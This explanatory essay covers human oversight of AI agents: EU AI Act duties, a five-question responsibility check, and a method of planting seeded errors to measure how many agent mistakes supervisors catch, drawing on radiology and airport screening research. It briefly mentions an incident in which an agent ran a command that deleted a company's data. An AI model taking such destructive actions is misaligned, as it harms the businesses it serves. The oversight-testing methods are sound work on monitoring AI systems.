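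The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Its human oversight rules cover high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those in some regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that repairs a shop's checkout normally would not.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

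- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- intervene or stop the system

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in it. Langer and colleagues explain that the provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. People who use AI privately have no duty of oversight under the Act.

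Dividing responsibility between the provider and the deployer leaves a gap. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and how much time they get. Even awareness may not help much. In Skitka's experiments, training reduced one kind of error, but reminders to verify did not help.

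Automation bias is also hard to prove. Showing that an overseer wrongly deferred to a system requires knowing what the right decision was, which Laux and Ruschemeier argue is difficult or impossible in many cases. Tests can avoid this problem by using seeded errors, because the testers already know the right decision.

The Act does not set a minimum catch rate or prescribe a test of whether oversight works. Technical standards could add detail, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on automation bias. As of 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was still developing its guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, according to Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi.

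Companies now have more time to prepare for the EU's rules on high-risk AI. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of those rules were due to apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the rules apply.

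Separate EU rules, not these articles, determine who pays for harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU applies strict product liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

### Five questions for each handoff

A company can check whether it has given responsibility to the right person before an accident happens. Langer and colleagues argue that overseers need sufficient control over the system, suitable knowledge of the situation and fitting intentions. Article 26 adds competence and authority, and the takeover experiments show that people also need time. These requirements lead to five questions about the person named for a handoff, answered here for the shop's engineer:

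| Condition | Question | The engineer on call |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Could they get the facts that revealed the danger? | No, the prompt left out the refunds |
| Time | Could even a slow responder have understood and acted before the harm? | Yes, the agent was waiting for an answer |
| Skill | Would they have recognised the danger and known what to do? | Probably, if they had known about the refunds |
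| Authority | Could they refuse without asking anyone or being punished for the delay? | Yes |
| Means | Did they have a control that would have prevented or reversed the harm? | Yes, refusing would have kept the records |

If any answer is "no", the allocation of responsibility is unsound. The shop should change the prompt to show what the records contain, or send such requests to someone who knows about refunds, because asking the engineer to be more careful would not give the engineer the missing fact.

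The answers should describe what happens in practice. An engineer may have a formal right to refuse but get a reprimand for every delayed release. If sign-off is only a custom, as it may have been before the Kiro outage, nobody has clear authority to insist on it. The company should also distinguish information that was unavailable from information the overseer ignored. If the refunds had been one click away, the engineer would have had a much weaker excuse.

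The company should ask the same questions about the people who arranged the handoff, not only about the person in the driver's seat. Vasquez passes all five if the test counts what an operator could have seen by watching the road. But Uber's managers pass most of them too. They could have reviewed how operators behaved, and they had the authority and means to put a second person in the car, monitor attention live and keep the Volvo's braking switched on. Uber made all three changes after the crash. The managers may have lacked skill, since the NTSB found that Uber had no staff with a background in safety management, but it could have hired people with that background.

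Someone who passes all five may still not act, like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A company that names an overseer therefore also has to tell that person what to protect, and avoid rewarding them for doing the opposite.

In the PocketOS incident, nobody had time to stop the deletion once it began, so the duty to prevent it had to fall on people who could act earlier. Crane didn't know what Railway's tokens could do, but Railway did, and it was in the best position to delay the agent's command.

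## How to run an oversight test on a working system

A company can answer those five questions from job descriptions and screenshots, but it has to run a test to find out whether a supervisor with the right information, time and authority actually stops mistakes.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to read customers' complaints, look up their orders and propose a refund or a refusal. A supervisor accepts, changes or rejects each proposal before it takes effect, and reviews 120 in a shift.

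### Deciding what the supervisor should catch

The shop first lists the errors it expects supervisors to stop. For each error, the shop also lists the record that reveals it and a harmless case that looks similar.

| Planted error | Where the evidence is | Similar harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Second refund for the same item | Payment history | First refund for another item in the same order |
| Refund larger than the item's price | Order details | Large refund for an expensive item |
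| Refund to a card that did not pay | Payment record | Refund split between the two cards that paid |
| Refusal of a refund the customer is owed | Delivery record and returns policy | Correct refusal of a late return |

Supervisors can open the evidence for every error in the table. They can't tell from their screens whether a customer is falsely claiming that a parcel arrived empty, so that case belongs in a test of the fraud team. The last row covers mistakes that cost the customer money, which supervisors may overlook if they think their job is to protect the shop.

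Before anyone sees a result, testers should also write down the correct response to each case and the lowest catch rate the organization will accept. Otherwise, managers who dislike the score can decide that the missed errors were too obscure to count.

### Planting errors safely

Radiologists have already worked out how to plant test cases in live work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each planted case had a fictitious name, an identification number and a suitable history, and stayed out of the official reporting system. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. None reported recognising a planted case.

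The shop can write 60 errors, 15 of each type, and attach them to invented customers. It needs two separate barriers against real effects in case one fails. For example, the invented accounts have no real cards attached, and the payment software rejects any refund to them. Before the test, testers should accept all 60 proposals themselves and confirm that no money, email or stock record has moved. They also have to intercept what a careful supervisor might do next, such as phoning the customer or freezing the account.

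The easiest way to plant an error is to replace the agent's proposal with a wrong one just before it reaches the supervisor. But if the supervisor asks the agent to explain the refund, the agent will have no record of proposing it. Testers can avoid this by giving the agent an incomplete payment history, so it makes the mistake itself, while the supervisor can still open the full history. This takes more preparation, and testers must discard any case where the agent gets the answer right anyway.

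Testers use the 60 harmless cases to measure the false-alarm rate. These cases also make it harder for supervisors to score well by spotting signs that a case was planted. If every planted case contained an error and involved an account opened last week, supervisors could score well by rejecting new accounts. After the test, testers can show supervisors a mixture of real and planted cases and ask them to guess which are which. If supervisors guess much better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably higher than the rate for real errors.

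### Comparing the supervisor with the alternatives

The shop needs to know how many errors would get through without the supervisor, and whether an automated checker would do as well. It can test running without a supervisor in a copy of the system, where every proposal takes effect automatically but no real money moves. These results are invented. In the last row, the checker blocks some proposals and the supervisor reviews the rest.

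| Arrangement | Errors stopped, out of 60 | 95% interval | Harmless cases blocked, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 6 | 5% to 20% | 0 |
| Supervisor | 30 | 38% to 62% | 2 |
| Automated checker | 39 | 52% to 76% | 3 |
| Checker, then supervisor | 45 | 63% to 84% | 4 |

In the first row, the payment company rejected six refunds that were larger than the original payment. Without that row, the shop would have credited its supervisors with catching them. The row is easy to leave out because it seems obvious that nobody will catch anything.

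### Varying the shift and following each case

Supervisors may do well in the first hour of a shift and badly in the fourth. The shop should therefore assign them at random to shorter or longer shifts and to lighter or heavier queues, and place the planted cases at random points in each shift. Each supervisor then sees some errors early and some late, so testers can compare each person's first hour with their last.

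Testing two shift lengths and two workloads together leaves only 15 of the 60 errors for each combination. If supervisors catch eight of those 15, the true catch rate could be from about 30% to 75%. A shop that can use only 60 errors should probably test its normal shift and leave the variations for later.

For each planted error, testers record whether the supervisor opened the evidence, rejected the proposal and corrected the error. Rejecting a $90 refund when the customer is owed $60 stops the overpayment but leaves the customer with nothing. The agent may propose the same $90 again an hour later, and another supervisor may accept it. Testers should keep the case open until the correct amount would have reached the customer, or until they can establish that it never would.

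### Why a test full of errors flatters the supervisor

The shop could finish the test in a day by putting all 60 errors and 60 harmless cases into one shift. But the test would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in normal work, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rare. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People could look for as long as they liked, so a time limit does not explain the misses.

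The radiologists showed the same effect. After the live phase, six of them read all 100 planted cases, half of which were cancers, in a single session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in live work, where about 1% of cases were cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in live work. The two settings also differed in other ways, but if anything radiologists should have tried harder with apparently real patients.

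The effect seems to come mostly from people wanting more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, while their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. Attention also matters. In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*) attributed most of the misses to drifting thoughts.

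Testers can estimate the catch rate in ordinary work by measuring d′ in a one-day test, looking up how often supervisors reject sound proposals in ordinary work, and calculating the catch rate that goes with that false-alarm rate. The estimate may still be too high, because it assumes that rarity changes only the threshold. In the mammogram data, radiologists had a d′ of about 1.8 in the session where cancers were common. At the 20% false-alarm rate of their live work, they should have caught about 83% of the cancers, but they caught 70%. In this small sample, the calculation corrected only part of the test's overestimate.

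### How many errors are enough?

A realistic test takes much longer. If the shop plants one error per 100 proposals, 60 errors require 6,000 proposals, or 50 shifts. Even then, the answer is rough. For a catch rate p measured on n errors, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 30 catches out of 60, this comes to 12.7 percentage points either way. The table above uses Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples and gives a range of about 38% to 62%. The shop therefore can't tell whether its supervisors stop 40% of the errors or 60%.

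A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If supervisors miss 5% of errors, the chance that they catch 60 in a row is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so a run of 60 catches is just compatible with a miss rate near 5%. The shop can accept that risk for duplicate $40 refunds, but a bank whose agent moves millions probably can't.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent, but results from the same supervisor tend to be similar. Suppose six supervisors see ten errors each and differ moderately in skill (a correlation of 0.1 between one supervisor's results). The 60 errors are worth only about 32 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 34% to 66%. Adding ten more supervisors would narrow it more than showing the same six supervisors ten more errors each.

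Comparing arrangements takes even more data. In the table, adding a supervisor to the checker raised the catch rate from 65% to 75%, but the true change could range from a six-point loss to a 26-point gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point gain, the shop would need about 330 errors in each arrangement, or 275 shifts for each arrangement that involves a supervisor.

The shop can answer that question with less effort by running the checker on thousands of invented errors by computer, then giving supervisors only the errors it missed. If supervisors catch 17 of 60, the interval for their catch rate on those errors is 19% to 41%. Since the checker misses 35% of all errors, supervisors would add about 6 to 14 points to the overall catch rate. This test takes 50 shifts and gives a far more precise estimate. The estimate may be slightly high, because planting that many missed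 errors makes them more common than they would normally be behind a checker.

### False bombs in airport baggage

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted cases during live work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners in the European Union whose score falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

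Airports use the false threats to make targets less rare as well as to score people, and laboratory evidence suggests that making targets less rare helps. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to search a crowded screen for either of two rare letters. They then added screens that always contained a target. Four-fifths of the added targets were one letter, and people's success at finding that letter on the ordinary screens rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat projection compared with airports that had not. Since US performance data are secret, outsiders can't check how large the effect is.

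The scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the false threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through a shoe or a gun lay in plain view. They judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was inside a bag. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since people who do better on false threats also do better on a separate certification test.

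Who runs the test can change the result. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports struggled to find testers whom screeners would not recognise.

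### What carries over to agents

The method suits refunds and approval prompts, which are short, frequent and separate from one another. It is harder to use on a week-long software project. Testers would have to invent a consistent history of files, messages and test results, and a programmer could spend half a day on a fault that never existed. A company could instead plant faults in a copy of an old project and accept that programmers will know it is a test.

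The shop should plant several types of error and keep changing them. If most planted errors are duplicate refunds, supervisors may get better at noticing duplicates and little else. Agents can also make mistakes that nobody has thought to plant, so the shop should add new types from its complaints and incident reports.

Live planting also changes what it measures. If the agent gets one proposal in 1,000 wrong and the shop plants one error per 100, supervisors see about 11 times as many errors as they would without planting. Their measured catch rate then applies to a queue with planted errors. That rate may fall if the shop stops planting, and nobody will be measuring it then. A shop that finds planting helpful therefore has a reason to make it permanent.

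The effect of feedback may depend on which decisions it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity made people even more reluctant to report targets when they got feedback after every decision. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, but only on the planted cases. This is probably because feedback on every decision mostly confirms that nothing was wrong, while feedback on planted errors reminds people that errors exist. The shop could tell supervisors about each planted error immediately to train them, or wait until the end of the shift to get a clean measurement.

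Supervisors who are more alert may also reject more proposals that are sound. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added many fake targets to a simulated screening task and told volunteers they were doing so. In the more realistic of two experiments, hits and false alarms both rose, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. The researchers decided against recommending a clinical trial. Such a change might still be worthwhile for the shop, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, but the shop should not describe the result as better judgement.

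### Consent and trust

All 14 radiologists gave written consent before the researchers planted any cases, and a hospital ethics board approved the study. An employee can't refuse a manager's request as freely as a volunteer can, so the shop should at least tell its supervisors in advance that it will plant cases, roughly how often, and what it will do with the results. It can keep the timing secret without deceiving anyone about the programme.

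The shop should not punish people for a few misses. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors on average has about a one in four chance of missing at least two of the next five, so ranking people on five cases each would penalize some good supervisors for bad luck. The shop can avoid this by reporting results for the whole team and giving individual results only to the person concerned, which also gives people less reason to warn each other that a test is under way.

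An employer can fairly argue that it has to act when a reviewer misses most errors over several months, because those misses let customers down. This holds only if there were enough cases, the evidence was within reach and the queue was manageable. If the whole team misses the same error, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause than the people.

Planting test cases has two further drawbacks. If testers plant one error and one harmless case per 100 proposals, each supervisor spends about 2% of the shift on customers who don't exist while real ones wait. Supervisors may also start to assume that anything odd is a test and skip the follow-up, such as reporting a stolen card. The shop needs a firm rule that supervisors treat every case as real until the testers say otherwise.

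### Testing again after a change

A catch rate applies to the particular model, screen and workload tested. A new model may make fewer but different mistakes, and the supervisors' experience with the old mistakes may not help them catch the new ones. The shop should test again when it changes the model, the approval screen, the agent's permissions or the number of proposals per shift.

When US airports brought in new X-ray machines between 2009 and 2012, software problems kept threat projection switched off on some of them for an extended period, according to GAO. Those airports lost their measurements while screeners were getting used to the new equipment. An organization can avoid this by waiting to launch a new approval screen until the planted cases work on it.

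A quick retest will reveal only a large change. If supervisors caught 30 of 60 errors before an update and 24 of 60 after it, the true change in their catch rate could be anywhere from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of eight. After such a result, the shop could collect more cases and, in the meantime, send large refunds to a second person. It should also hold back some planted cases for later tests, because supervisors may remember old ones.

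No regulator seems to have published a protocol for testing whether overseers catch an agent's errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and experiments, which are expensive and depend on the setting. Lazar works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, but the paper is research, not official guidance. The version published a year later, *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, also raises the question of when to update a test.

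A company can use both methods. A checklist is enough to confirm that the payment history opens and the reject button works, and staff can go through it after every update. Only planted errors can show whether supervisors use these features, so the shop should reserve its 50 shifts for changes that could affect what supervisors notice.
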